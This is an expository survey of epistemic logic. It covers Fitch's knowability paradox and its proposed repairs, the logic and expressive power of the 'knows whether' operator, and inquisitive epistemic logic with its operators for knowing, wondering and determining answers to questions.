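Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that if something is actually true, it is possible to know that it is actually true. In one of her examples, scientists have a single chance to land a probe on a disintegrating comet. The probe breaks, so they never learn what the comet was made of. If the landing had succeeded, they would have known its composition. They could also have known that if the probe had broken, the comet would have had the same composition and nobody would ever have known it. They would then have known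 that a sentence of Fitch's form is true of the situation in which the probe breaks. This involves no contradiction, because they have this knowledge in a different possible situation from the one in which nobody knows the composition.

Williamson objected that people in a merely possible situation have no way to single out ours. If their description of it included the comet's composition, they would know only the trivial fact that in a situation where the comet is made of ice, it is made of ice. A description that leaves the composition out might also fit situations in which the comet is made of something else.

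Edgington replied in 2010 that people in the other possible situation could refer to ours by the point at which the two histories separated, for example as the situation in which the landing went wrong. Schlöder answers that this is too vague when an event has many possible outcomes. Two dice can land in 36 ways, so "the other outcome" doesn't pick out one of them.

On Schlöder's own proposal, a truth is knowable if somebody knows it, or if a particular inquiry that nobody successfully carried out would have revealed that it was true anyway. If Schlöder had counted the oats in the bowl, he would have known that their number would have been the same even if he hadn't counted them. He could also have known that, if he hadn't counted them, nobody would ever have known the number.

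This requires our world to be among the closest alternatives to the world where the inquiry succeeds. Heylen and Morales Carbonell discuss an earlier objection by Heylen. Suppose you mean to search a cupboard for cookies, but a child starts crying before you reach the kitchen. If you had completed the search, the closest alternatives would arguably have been ones where you gave up halfway, perhaps because you heard an ice cream van. Our world, where you never started, would have been further away. Heylen suggests comparing such inquiries step by step. A harder case is a pebble that existed long before intelligent life. Heylen and Morales Carbonell think Schlöder could exclude this case by counting only inquiries that actual people could carry out, but the pebble's existence would then be an unknowable truth.

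On Edgington's approach, the requirement that we can know whether a proposition is true is no easier to meet than the requirement that we can know that it is true. The sentence "Actually, the comet was made of ice" keeps its truth value when we consider other possible situations. So if it is true, anyone who could know whether it is true could know that it is.

### Restricting the principle

Other repairs keep the original notion of knowability but apply the principle to fewer truths. Artemov and Protopopescu restrict it to truths that remain true throughout verification. Fitch's sentence doesn't qualify, because verifying its first half makes its second half false. *The Knowability Paradox and Unsuccessful Updates* (2020) also traces the paradox to announcements that make themselves false, and proposes a restriction on that basis.

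Stability is a natural condition, since it ensures that an agent who comes to know whether a truth holds will know that it does. Schlöder objects that it does little to help philosophers who identify truth with knowability. Some truths are unstable and so not knowable, and a falsehood that becomes true during verification still counts as knowable. The objection is serious for those philosophers, but it doesn't affect anyone who only wants to say which truths an inquirer can hope to discover.

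Neil Tennant restricts the principle less, excluding only propositions that nobody could know without contradiction. Critics say the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that the interesting dispute is whether any truths are unknowable for reasons other than logic.

More recently, *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (Fan 2026) rejects Fitch's assumption that if the principle covers both p and "nobody knows that p", it also covers "p and nobody knows that p". Fan argues that the principle should cover only propositions that people can grasp, and that people may be unable to grasp some combinations of propositions they can grasp individually. This is plausible for very long combinations but harder to accept for Fitch's sentence, which most people can easily understand.

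### Knowing whether you know everything

The theorem might seem to conflict with Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, who argues that a rational agent can't know whether she knows everything. Rathke represents a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. The set of all worlds, Ω, represents a trivial truth, such as that it is either raining or not raining. Rathke makes two assumptions about knowledge:

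- Truth: if the agent knows a proposition, it is true.
- Monotonicity: if one proposition implies another, an agent who knows the first also knows the second.

Many models also assume Necessitation, which means the agent knows Ω in every world. Rathke doesn't, so there may be worlds where ¬KΩ is true. In such a world the agent knows nothing, because every proposition implies Ω and she would know Ω if she knew any of them.

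Rathke interprets ¬KΩ as the agent's lack of knowledge and proves that she can never know it. Suppose she did. By Truth, ¬KΩ would be true, so she would not know Ω. But ¬KΩ implies Ω, as every proposition does, so by Monotonicity she would also know Ω, which is the same kind of contradiction as in Fitch's argument. The agent can learn something new and realise that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, just as Alice can know that she was ignorant about the rain a moment ago. But she can't know that her present knowledge is incomplete in this sense.

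Rathke concludes that she can't know whether she knows everything, but the proof shows only that she can't know that she doesn't. She may still be able to know that she does. Suppose there are two worlds, one where she knows every true proposition and one where she knows nothing. Both of Rathke's assumptions hold. In the first world, KΩ is one of the true propositions she knows, so she knows whether KΩ.

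KΩ is also a strange interpretation of "she knows everything". In S5, every agent knows Ω in every world. Even Zoe knows it, though she can't tell whether there is a dog in her yard. In the ordinary sense, somebody who knows everything knows whether each proposition is true, so she considers only one world possible. An S5 agent always knows whether she knows everything in this sense, because she knows what she knows and what she doesn't.

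Rathke's result is compatible with the theorem about announcements because the two rest on different assumptions. The last step of the theorem's proof uses Necessitation to infer that the agent knows that φ if φ is true in all the remaining worlds. Without Necessitation, an agent who knew nothing before the announcement might still know nothing afterwards, even if φ had the same truth value in all the remaining worlds. With Necessitation, the step is valid, but ¬KΩ is false in every world, so Rathke's theorem shows only that nobody can know a contradiction.

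## What is lost when "knows whether" is the only operator?

In possible-worlds models, anyone who knows that p and knows that p implies q also knows that q. Logicians call this principle distribution and routinely use it in proofs about knowledge, but it fails for "knows whether".

Suppose Ann knows that a speaker isn't coming to a conference but has no idea if there will be a dinner. Let p mean that the speaker is coming and q that there will be a dinner. Ann considers two worlds possible:

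| World | p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | false | true |
| v | false | true | true |

In logic, "p implies q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so here it is true in both worlds. Ann therefore knows whether p and knows whether p implies q, but she doesn't know whether q. Fan and colleagues use a model like this one to show that the following formula isn't valid:

Kw(p → q) → (Kw p → Kw q)

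Stronger assumptions about knowledge don't help, because Ann's two worlds can form a single cell of an S5 model.

The same two worlds refute a related principle, that somebody who knows whether a sentence is true also knows whether each of its consequences is true. "The speaker is coming and there will be a dinner" implies "There will be a dinner". Ann knows whether the first sentence is true, since it is false in both worlds, but she doesn't know whether the second is.

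Distribution fails here only because Ann thinks p is false. If she thought p was true, p would be true in every world she considers possible, so "p implies q" would have the same truth value as q in each of them. Then if she knew whether p implies q, she would also know whether q.

### The basic axioms

Without distribution, logicians need other principles for reasoning with Kw. Fan and colleagues start from the tautologies of propositional logic and add three axioms:

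| Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| Kw φ ↔ Kw ¬φ | Knowing whether φ is the same as knowing whether not-φ. |
| Kw(χ → φ) ∧ Kw(¬χ → φ) → Kw φ | Anyone who knows whether χ implies φ, and whether not-χ implies φ, knows whether φ. |
| Kw φ → Kw(φ → ψ) ∨ Kw(¬φ → χ) | Anyone who knows whether φ either knows whether φ implies ψ or knows whether not-φ implies χ, whatever ψ and χ are. |

The second axiom holds because φ is true exactly when both conditionals are true. If each conditional has the same truth value in all the worlds an agent considers possible, so does φ.

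The third axiom covers the two ways of knowing whether φ. An agent who knows that φ is false also knows that "φ implies ψ" is true, as Ann did. An agent who knows that φ is true also knows that "not-φ implies χ" is true, for the same reason.

The system also has three rules. From φ and "φ implies ψ", we may infer ψ. If φ is a theorem, so is Kw φ. If two formulas are provably equivalent, so are the formulas we get by putting Kw in front of each. In ordinary epistemic logic, the third rule follows from distribution. Here it is a separate assumption, and without it we couldn't replace part of a formula with an equivalent formula.

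Fan and colleagues prove that these axioms and rules are complete, meaning that they yield every formula that is true in all possible-worlds models. Van der Hoek and Lomuscio's earlier system for ignorance yields the same formulas, but one of its axioms places four conditions on four different sentences. Fan and colleagues find their system simpler but admit that this is a matter of taste.

An algorithm can also decide whether any given Kw formula is valid. Wang favours giving phrases such as "knows what" and "knows how" their own operators, and points out that languages that use quantifiers to express these phrases are often undecidable. This is a good reason to treat "knows what" as a single operator, but it doesn't favour "whether" over "that", because the ordinary logic of "knows that" is decidable too.

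### Opinions without a direction

When knowledge is factive, each operator can define the other, so the two languages can express the same things over reflexive models, in which every world is accessible from itself. Nothing is lost in S5, whose models are all reflexive, but some expressive power is lost when the operator represents belief instead of knowledge.

For belief, let B p mean that somebody believes that p, and let Kw p mean that they are settled on p, so that they believe either that p or that not-p. Suppose a bridge is open, and let p say so. Ann is sure that it is open, and Bob is sure that it is closed. We can describe each of them with a separate model that has two worlds:

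| Person | Actual world | Only world the person considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | p is true | p is true |
| Bob | p is true | p is false |

All other facts are the same in Ann's actual world as in Bob's. Each world in the last column has an arrow only to itself, so both people are also aware of what they believe.

B p is true of Ann and false of Bob, but no formula built with Kw is true of one and false of the other. We can show this by building up the formulas step by step. Plain facts have the same truth values in the two actual worlds. If two sentences each have the same truth value in both worlds, so do their negations and their conjunction. Every sentence of the form Kw ψ is true in both actual worlds, because each person considers only one world possible, and ψ can't be both true and false there.

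So no Kw formula is equivalent to B p, and the language with Kw is strictly weaker than the language with B. Fan and colleagues prove this with the same pair of models, which satisfy the usual assumptions that people's beliefs are consistent and that people know what they do and don't believe. A similar pair gives the same result for models where all arrows run in both directions but worlds may lack loops.

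The result is stronger than the observation that Kw p doesn't reveal which opinion somebody holds. With knowledge, we can find out which answer somebody knows by checking whether p is true. With belief, a list of every fact about the world and every question on which Bob is settled will still be the same as Ann's.

Fan (2015), in *Logics of Strong Noncontingency*, studies an operator that distinguishes Ann from Bob, based on a later analysis of "knows whether" by Hintikka. Applied to belief, it is the true-belief operator TB from epistemic planning, so TB p holds for Ann and not for Bob. Fan shows that distribution fails for this operator too, and that the operator is weaker than "believes that", even if everyone's beliefs are consistent.

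### How ignorance reveals belief

Ann and Bob are unusual in having made up their minds on every question. If someone is undecided about even one question, we can use that question to work out what they believe about others.

Suppose Ann is still sure that the bridge is open and Bob is still sure that it is closed, but neither has an opinion on whether it will rain tomorrow. Let r mean that it will rain tomorrow, and consider the conditional ¬p → r, "If the bridge is closed, it will rain tomorrow".

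In every world Ann considers possible, the bridge is open, so the conditional is true and she is settled on it. In every world Bob considers possible, the bridge is closed, so the conditional is true exactly when it will rain. Since he is undecided about the rain, he is undecided about the conditional. For anyone who is undecided about r, we therefore have

B p = Kw p ∧ Kw(¬p → r)

This makes use of the failure of distribution. Ann is settled on "the bridge is closed" and on "if the bridge is closed, it will rain", but not on "it will rain". As with the conference dinner, this can happen only if she thinks the bridge is not closed. Fan and colleagues prove in general that an agent who is undecided about something believes that φ is false exactly when, for some χ, the agent is settled on φ and on "φ implies χ" but undecided about χ.

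This doesn't define belief, because the choice of χ depends on the agent. If Carol has a firm opinion about tomorrow's weather, we need a different question for her. No question will work for people like the original Ann and Bob, who have a firm opinion about everything.

Real people are always undecided about something, so the method would apply to all of them. A modeller could even turn it into a definition by adding a fact r on which nobody ever has an opinion, such as the result of a coin toss that nobody sees. The equation above would then hold for every agent in every world, but the model would have an extra variable unrelated to the problem.

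Fan and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that their axioms are complete. Such proofs usually build one large model, where each world is a consistent set of formulas that is as large as possible. With "knows that", an arrow leads from world s to world t if t contains every formula that the agent knows at s. A set of Kw formulas doesn't list what the agent knows, so Fan and colleagues first look for a formula whose truth value the agent doesn't know at s. If there is one, they use the pattern to find the formulas that the agent rejects at s, and draw an arrow to t if t contains the negations of all of these.

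### Properties that "whether" can't define

Much of the appeal of ordinary epistemic logic comes from a match between simple formulas and properties of the arrows. Take a frame, which is a model without the facts, so just worlds and arrows. The formula K p → p is true in every world of a frame, however we distribute the facts, exactly when every world has a loop. We can therefore say that this formula defines reflexivity. Other simple formulas define the other standard properties:

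| Property of the arrows | Meaning | Formula with K |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Every world has an arrow to itself. | K p → p |
| Serial | Every world has at least one arrow leading from it. | K p → ¬K ¬p |
| Transitive | If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u. | K p → K K p |
| Symmetric | If an arrow leads from w to v, one leads back. | p → K ¬K ¬p |
| Euclidean | If arrows lead from w to v and from w to u, one leads from v to u. | ¬K p → K ¬K p |

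No formula or set of formulas with Kw defines any of these five properties. Fan and colleagues prove this with two frames. One has three worlds, with arrows from the first to the second and from the second to the third. The other has a single world with an arrow to itself.

No world in either frame has more than one arrow leading from it, so every formula of the form Kw φ is true in every world, and we can replace it with any trivial truth. The resulting formula contains no Kw, so it is valid either in both frames or in neither. The two frames therefore make the same Kw formulas valid. But the single world with a loop has all five properties, and the row of three worlds has none of them. A formula that defined one of these properties would have to be valid in the single-world frame and not in the three-world frame, so no Kw formula defines any of them.

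Translating the usual formula for reflexivity shows what goes wrong. If we replace K p with p ∧ Kw p, then K p → p becomes

p ∧ Kw p → p

This is a tautology, so it places no restriction on the arrows. The translation already assumes that knowledge is factive, so the translated formula can't impose that as a condition.

The two languages are equally expressive over reflexive models, although only the one with "knows that" can define reflexivity. These results are compatible because the first compares formulas only on models already assumed to be reflexive, while defining reflexivity takes a formula that picks out the reflexive frames from all frames. Somebody who uses only Kw can therefore reason about factive knowledge as well as anybody else, but has to stipulate outside the language that knowledge is factive.

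The proof depends on classical logic. Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva (2024), in *Non-contingency in a paraconsistent setting*, use a logic where a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. They suggest using it to compare the testimony of witnesses, who may contradict themselves or leave something out. Their operator means that a sentence has the same value in all accessible worlds. If only one world is accessible and p is neither true nor false there, then "p has the same value in all accessible worlds" is also neither true nor false. Such sentences are therefore no longer trivially true when only one world is accessible.

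Kozhemiachenko and Vashentseva prove that this operator can define the reflexive frames, the S4 frames (reflexive and transitive) and the S5 frames. For example, a frame is reflexive exactly when the truth of Kw p always guarantees the truth of "p or not-p". If the actual world is accessible from itself, p must be true or false there for Kw p to be true. If it isn't, we can leave p without a value there and make it true everywhere else, so that Kw p is true but "p or not-p" is not. In classical logic, "p or not-p" is always true, so the condition holds on every frame and can't single out the reflexive ones.

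### Axioms for particular kinds of model

Logicians normally axiomatize the logic of reflexive or transitive models by adding the formula that defines the property. That method isn't available with Kw. Van der Hoek and Lomuscio proposed an extra axiom for transitive models, but Fan and colleagues found a transitive model where it is false, and van der Hoek and Lomuscio confirmed the mistake.

Fan and colleagues instead add the following axioms to the basic system:

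| Models | Added axioms |
|---|---|
| Reflexive | Kw φ ∧ Kw(φ → ψ) ∧ φ → Kw ψ |
| Transitive | Kw φ → Kw(Kw φ ∨ ψ) |
| Euclidean | ¬Kw φ → Kw(¬Kw φ ∨ ψ) |
| S4 | the reflexive axiom, and Kw φ → Kw Kw φ |
| S5 | the reflexive axiom, and ¬Kw φ → Kw ¬Kw φ |

The reflexive axiom is distribution with the extra condition that φ is true. Under that condition, an agent whose knowledge is factive and who knows whether φ must know that φ, so distribution works for that agent.

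The transitive axiom is more surprising. Transitivity corresponds to the idea that people who believe something believe that they believe it. The obvious version for Kw is

Kw φ → Kw Kw φ

If someone knows whether φ is true, they also know whether they know whether φ is true. This principle is valid in transitive models, but Fan and colleagues show that adding it to the basic system isn't enough to axiomatize those models completely.

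Suppose Ann considers two worlds possible. The bridge is open (p) in both, but the ferry is running (q) in only one. From each of these worlds, arrows lead to one world where the bridge is open and one where it is closed, and this pair looks the same in both cases. No arrows lead any further.

Ann is therefore sure that the bridge is open, but also sure that she has no opinion about it. This couldn't happen in a transitive model, but the obvious axiom doesn't exclude it, because Kw p is false in both of the worlds she considers possible. She is settled on whether she is settled on p, although she has the wrong answer. The obvious axiom holds for every sentence in every world of this model, and so does everything we can derive from it in the basic system.

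The stronger axiom fails here. It implies that Ann is settled on "I am settled on p, or the ferry is running". The first half of this sentence is false in both worlds, so the whole sentence is true only if the ferry is running, and she is undecided about that. In a transitive model, the first half would be true in every world she considered possible, so the sentence would be true there whether or not the ferry was running. The added ψ, like tomorrow's rain earlier, lets us determine which way somebody is settled.

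The obvious axiom for the Euclidean case has the reverse problem. It allows someone who has no opinion about p to be sure that they have one, and adding ψ excludes this.

The obvious versions are enough for S4 and S5 because these systems also include the reflexive axiom. If Ann's knowledge is factive and she knows whether she knows whether p, she can't be wrong about the answer. The added ψ is needed only where people can be mistaken.

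The standard logic of belief combines the transitive and Euclidean properties with seriality, which ensures that people's beliefs are consistent. The axioms for the first two properties are complete for models that have them, and seriality needs no further axiom. If no arrows lead from a world, we can add a loop there without changing the truth value of any Kw formula, because Kw φ is true in that world either way. Kw therefore can't express the difference between somebody whose beliefs are contradictory and somebody who considers exactly one world possible and is right about it.

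### Axioms for announcements

For public announcements, Fan and colleagues add axioms that let us rewrite any formula containing announcements as one without them. The main one is

[φ]Kw ψ ↔ (φ → (Kw[φ]ψ ∨ Kw[φ]¬ψ))

The corresponding axiom for "knows that" has only one case on the right, φ → K[φ]ψ. Kw needs two because [φ]ψ is true in any world where φ is false, since nobody can truthfully announce φ there.

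Suppose Zoe can hear a hen but not a dog, and let φ be "There is exactly one animal in your yard" and ψ be "There is a dog". If the yard contains only a hen, Zoe hears clucking and considers two worlds possible, one with both animals and one with only the hen. In the first, φ is false and can't be truthfully announced, so [φ]ψ and [φ]¬ψ both count as true. In the second, [φ]ψ is false and [φ]¬ψ is true. Zoe therefore knows whether [φ]¬ψ but not whether [φ]ψ. If the yard contains only a dog, she knows whether [φ]ψ but not whether [φ]¬ψ, so each half of the axiom covers one of the two cases.

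We can always rewrite announcements in this way, so adding them to the language doesn't increase what it can express. It therefore doesn't supply the expressive power that Kw lacks for belief.

### How long the formulas get

Even where both languages can express the same thing, one may need a much longer formula. Kw φ translates to K φ ∨ K ¬φ, which contains φ twice. If φ contains Kw, we have to translate it in both places, so each level of nesting roughly doubles the formula's length. A chain of ten Kw operators in front of p becomes a formula with 1,024 copies of p.

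Translating in the other direction is no better, as the planners' lists of atoms showed. A chain of ten K operators applied to p also becomes a formula with 1,024 copies of p.

These figures come from the most obvious translations, so they don't rule out much shorter ones. For translating "whether" into "that", van Ditmarsch, Fan and colleagues do rule them out in *Some Exponential Lower Bounds on Formula-size in Modal Logic*, if the translation has to work in all possible-worlds models. They prove that any formula with "knows that" that is equivalent to n nested Kw operators in front of a variable must contain at least 2ⁿ occurrences of variables, even with one agent and one variable.

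The proof goes up one level of nesting at a time. Call a model positive at level n if the formula with n Kw operators is true there, and negative if it is false. Level 1 uses two positive models and one negative model. In one positive model, the agent considers possible only worlds where p is true, and in the other, only worlds where p is false. In the negative model, the agent considers both kinds possible.

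Each further level again has two positive models. In the first, the agent considers only positive models from the level below possible, and in the second, only negative ones. In the new negative models, the agent considers a mixture possible. A formula with "knows that" must be true in both positive models and false in the negative ones. For the first positive model, it needs a part that is true in the lower positive models and false in the lower negative ones, and for the second, a part that does the opposite. The two parts can't overlap, and each must be at least as long as the shortest formula for the level below, so the minimum length at least doubles.

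Over all models, then, Kw can express less than K, but it can express some things in exponentially less space. The saving applies to formulas written out in full. A program can store φ once and refer to it twice, so that each level of nesting adds only a few symbols. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues confirm that this kind of storage can save an exponential amount of space in general.

The theorem doesn't establish that Kw makes formulas about knowledge shorter. The models in the proof have no loops, so the agents in them can be mistaken. If we consider only reflexive models, more formulas count as equivalent, so a formula may have shorter equivalents. The theorem also gives no minimum length for translating "that" into "whether". Over all models, no such translation exists, as Ann and Bob's opinions about the bridge showed.

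A result about a different connective comes closer to the case of knowledge. Berkholz, Kuske and Schwarz (2024), in *Boolean Basis, Formula Size, and Number of Modal Operators*, study bi-implication, or "if and only if". Without it, we can express x ↔ y as

(x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y)

This contains x and y twice, so nested bi-implications cause the same doubling as nested Kw operators. In propositional logic, better translations avoid the doubling and grow only polynomially in length. Berkholz and colleagues prove that no translation can do this once the language can also express what an agent considers possible. For the class of all models and for the class of reflexive models, they give formulas whose length is proportional to n but whose shortest equivalents without ↔ contain at least 2ⁿ modal operators.

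Making φ true in more worlds can change Kw φ from true to false or from false to true. Suppose an agent considers two worlds possible. If φ is false in both, Kw φ is true. If we make φ true in one of them, Kw φ becomes false, and if we make it true in the other as well, Kw φ becomes true again. The connective ↔ behaves similarly, because making x true can change x ↔ y in either direction, depending on y. This can't happen with "and", "or" or "knows that", where making an argument true never changes the result from true to false. The similarity between Kw and ↔ makes it plausible that Kw also saves exponential space in reflexive models, but the theorem is about ↔ and doesn't prove this.

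In S5 with a single agent, by contrast, Berkholz and colleagues prove that removing ↔ causes only polynomial growth. "Ann considers it possible that φ" has the same truth value in every world of her cell, so we can move it out of a larger formula and treat separately the cases where it is true and where it is false. Repeating this turns a deeply nested formula into a shallow one, and replacing ↔ in a shallow formula adds relatively little to its size. Berkholz and colleagues leave open the cases of models that are reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, or reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

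The same method works for Kw, because "Ann knows whether φ" also has the same truth value throughout her cell. For a single agent in S5, formulas can therefore be translated between "whether" and "that" in either direction with only polynomial growth in size.

The method fails with several agents. Bob may know whether p in some of the worlds in Ann's cell and not in others, so we can't move "Bob knows whether p" out of a sentence about what Ann knows. In S5, a chain about one agent never needs more than one operator, so the chains people actually use are the ones that alternate between agents. The programs for sending a bit over an unreliable line nest operators at most three deep, and at that depth even the most obvious translation produces no more than eight copies of p.

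## Can one operator serve for both statements and questions?

K and Kw both apply to statements. If p means that the speaker is coming, Kw turns p into the question whether she is coming. Inquisitive semantics instead has a formula ?p for the yes-or-no question whether p, and a single knowledge operator K that applies to both p and ?p. "Ann knows that the speaker is coming" is K p, and "Ann knows whether the speaker is coming" is K ?p. This is closer to English, which uses the verb "know" for both.

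Ivano Ciardelli and Floris Roelofsen developed this idea into inquisitive epistemic logic. Since a question is neither true nor false in the ordinary sense, they needed a notion more general than truth at a world.

### Information states

An information state is a set of possible worlds. It represents a body of information, and the worlds in it are the ones compatible with that information, so a smaller set represents more information. A state supports a statement if the information establishes it, and supports a question if the information answers it. Ciardelli, in *The dynamic logic of stating and asking*, uses the following clauses:

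- A state supports p if p is true at every world in the state.
- It supports φ ∧ ψ if it supports both φ and ψ.
- It supports φ ⩔ ψ if it supports φ or supports ψ.
- It supports φ → ψ if every subset of it that supports φ also supports ψ.
- It supports ⊥, a contradiction, only if it contains no worlds.

The symbol ⩔ stands for inquisitive disjunction, which forms questions. Negation is defined by ¬φ = φ → ⊥, so a state supports ¬p if p is false at every world in it. The yes-or-no question is

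?p = p ⩔ ¬p

A state therefore supports ?p if p is true throughout the state or false throughout it.

The language also has the ordinary "or", with φ ∨ ψ defined as ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ). Every state supports p ∨ ¬p, because p is either true or false at each world, but a state supports p ⩔ ¬p only if it settles whether p is true.

If a state supports a formula, so do all its subsets, so more information never removes support. A formula is true at a world if the state containing only that world supports it. A state supports a statement exactly when the statement is true at every world in the state. Questions are the formulas for which this equivalence fails. For example, ?p is true at every world, because a single world always settles whether p, but a state that contains both p-worlds and not-p-worlds doesn't support it.

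### From ?p to knowing whether p

The clause for knowledge is the same for statements and questions. K φ is true at a world if the set of worlds that the agent considers possible there supports φ.

If φ is the statement p, this is the usual definition of knowing that p. If φ is the question ?p, the set has to support p ⩔ ¬p, so it has to support p or support ¬p. In the first case the agent knows that p, and in the second she knows that not-p. Therefore

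K ?p = K p ∨ K ¬p

which is the definition of Kw p. K ?p is itself a statement, so we can form a question from it. "Ann knows whether Bob knows whether p", or Kw_a Kw_b p, becomes K_a ?K_b ?p.

The same operator, K, can express both main analyses of "knows whether p or q". The first, K(p ⩔ q), is equivalent to K p ∨ K q. The second, which Aloni and colleagues prefer, is K(?p ∧ ?q), which is equivalent to Kw p ∧ Kw q.

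In *Modalities in the Realm of Questions*, Ciardelli proves that an agent knows a formula exactly when she knows at least one of its resolutions, a finite list of statements that answer it. We can therefore always translate knowledge of a question into "knows that".

### When one answer settles another

Suppose the organisers of a conference will hold a dinner if and only if the speaker comes. Ann knows this, but she doesn't know whether the speaker is coming. Let p mean that the speaker is coming and q that there will be a dinner. Ann considers two worlds possible. At w, both p and q are true, and at v both are false.

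| Information state | Supports ?p | Supports ?q |
|---|---|---|
| w and v | no | no |
| w only | yes | yes |
| v only | yes | yes |

Ann's state contains both worlds, so she doesn't know whether the speaker is coming or whether there will be a dinner. But every subset of her state that supports ?p also supports ?q. Her state therefore supports ?p → ?q, which makes K(?p → ?q) true. That is, she knows that whether the speaker is coming determines whether there will be a dinner.

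Ciardelli points out that a state can support ?p → ?q in exactly four ways, by establishing q, ¬q, p ↔ q or p ↔ ¬q. If it establishes q or ¬q, the question about the dinner is already settled. Ann's state establishes p ↔ q. Since knowing a formula means knowing one of its resolutions, we get

K(?p → ?q) = Kw q ∨ Kw(p ↔ q)

We can therefore express this dependence with only Kw too, but the formula is much longer when the dinner depends on several questions. If it depends on whether the speaker comes and whether the hall is free, there are four combinations of answers. A rule assigns dinner or no dinner to each combination, so there are 16 possible rules. With three questions there are 256. We can shorten the translation by treating each combination separately, but the number of combinations still doubles with each question.

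### Distribution for questions

Distribution fails for Kw, since somebody can know whether p and whether p implies q without knowing whether q. By contrast, the following formula is valid:

K(?p → ?q) → (K ?p → K ?q)

If an agent's state supports ?p → ?q, then every subset of the state that supports ?p also supports ?q. The state is a subset of itself, so if it supports ?p, it also supports ?q. The same argument works for any two formulas, so distribution holds for all statements and questions.

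The two principles differ in where the question mark goes. Kw(p → q) is K ?(p → q), which means that the agent knows whether the conditional p → q is true. K(?p → ?q) means that she knows how to get from an answer about p to an answer about q. In the counterexample to distribution for Kw, Ann knew that the speaker wasn't coming but had no idea if there would be a dinner. Her state supports ?p but not ?q, so it doesn't support ?p → ?q, and the example doesn't refute distribution for K.

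Statements and questions can also appear in the same conditional. "If the speaker comes, will there be a dinner?" is written p → ?q, and a state supports it if it establishes p → q or p → ¬q. By distribution, someone who knows the answer to this question and learns that the speaker is coming will know whether there will be a dinner.

Dependence is especially useful for questions about many things at once. If we fix who is a parent of whom, we also fix who is a grandparent of whom. Philosophers call this global supervenience. Ciardelli and Conti (2026), in *Labelled Sequents for Inquisitive First-Order Modal Logic*, express such claims with formulas of the form

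□(∀x ?Px → ∀x ?Qx)

where □ means "in all relevant possibilities" and ∀x ?Px is the question which objects are P. For relations such as parenthood, P and Q apply to pairs of people. Ciardelli had shown that the standard logic of necessity with quantifiers cannot express global supervenience at all, so here the question-forming operators add expressive power.

### Wondering

Suppose it is raining, and Bob and Carol are in a room without windows. Bob wants to cycle home and is wondering whether it is raining. Carol is staying late and doesn't care. Bob and Carol consider the same worlds possible, so a description of what each knows about the weather won't distinguish them.

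Inquisitive epistemic logic therefore also records the information states that each agent is trying to reach. If an agent would be satisfied with some state, then any state with more information would do as well, so the collection includes all its subsets. Together, the states in the collection contain exactly the worlds that the agent considers possible. The operator E, read "entertains", uses this collection:

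- E φ is true at a world if every information state that the agent is trying to reach there supports φ.

Let p mean that it is raining, which is true at r and false at d. The actual world is r.

| Agent | Largest states the agent is trying to reach | K ?p | E ?p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | r only | true | true |
| Bob | r only, or d only | false | true |
| Carol | r and d together | false | false |

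Ann counts as entertaining the question because she already has the answer, and no further information could take it away. Wondering therefore needs an extra condition:

W ?p = ¬K ?p ∧ E ?p

An agent wonders whether p if she doesn't know whether p and every state she is trying to reach would settle the question. In the example, only Bob meets both conditions.

For statements, E and K are equivalent. If p is true throughout every state that Bob is trying to reach, it is true at every world he considers possible, so he already knows it. Wondering that p would therefore require him to both know that p and not know it. This fits English usage, which allows "wonder whether" but not "wonder that".

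Unlike K ?p, E ?p cannot be translated into attitudes to statements. Applied to statements, both K and E depend only on which worlds an agent considers possible, and these are the same for Bob and Carol. E can therefore express something that neither "knows that" nor "knows whether" can. It also supports inferences about what people want to find out. Suppose a traveller wants to establish that at least one of the bridge, the ferry and the tunnel is open, and to know which. If she knows that the bridge is closed, it follows that she wants to establish that the ferry or the tunnel is open, and to know which.

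Ciardelli's dynamic logic also models asking a question in public. If somebody asks aloud whether it is raining, the question removes no worlds, because it gives no information about the weather. But every agent stops being satisfied with states that leave the question open, so Carol starts to wonder too. If somebody then announces that it is raining, the announcement removes the dry world and everybody has the answer. This is idealised, since a real person could hear the question and still not care about the answer.

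Some questions give information. In this logic, asking p ⩔ q removes the worlds where both p and q are false, because the question presupposes that at least one of them is true. Ciardelli mentions an alternative account, on which speakers must establish the presupposition before they can properly ask the question.

### What an agent's action determines

The pattern that defines wondering also appears in a logic that is not about knowledge. For example, Alice and Bob are making a clay animal for Charlie. Alice moulds a cat, a dog or a cow, and Bob chooses red, blue or green without looking at the animal. There are nine possible outcomes, and any choice by either of them leaves three open.

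It is natural to say that Alice determines the shape of the animal and Bob determines its colour. If Charlie asked for a red cat and gets a blue one, he should complain to Bob. "The shape of the animal" isn't a proposition that Alice makes true. Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, treats it as a question, and proposes that an agent determines the answer to a question if two conditions hold:

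- The possible outcomes, taken together, don't already settle the question.
- Each action available to the agent would settle it, whatever the others do.

These conditions correspond to ¬K φ and E φ. The set of possible outcomes replaces the set of worlds an agent considers possible, and the sets of outcomes that her actions leave open replace the states she is trying to reach.

Alice meets both conditions for the question of what shape the animal will be, because all three shapes are possible and each of her choices fixes one. She doesn't meet them for the colour. Neither child determines whether the animal will be a red cat, because if Alice moulds a cat, the answer still depends on Bob, and if Bob chooses red, it still depends on Alice.

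Earlier logics of action mostly describe what agents can force, such as Alice forcing the animal to be a cat. "Alice determines whether it is a cat" is more neutral because it leaves the outcome open, as "Ann knows whether it is raining" does. Ciardelli finds it striking that wondering and determining share a logical structure. The resemblance is purely formal, but it shows that operators on questions are useful outside epistemology.

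### Knowing a value

A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, but "What is Ann's four-digit PIN?" has 10,000. Plaza's operator Kv expresses knowledge of such a value. Kv_i c, read "agent i knows the value of c", is true at a world if c has the same value at every world that i considers possible there. If c could only be 0 or 1, knowing its value would be the same as knowing whether c is 1.

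We could write "Ann knows the PIN" as a disjunction with 10,000 parts: "Ann knows that it is 0000, or Ann knows that it is 0001", and so on. Wang points out that this fails if there are infinitely many possible values. Fan and colleagues also distinguish "knows whether", which is definable in terms of "knows that", from "knows the value", which is not.

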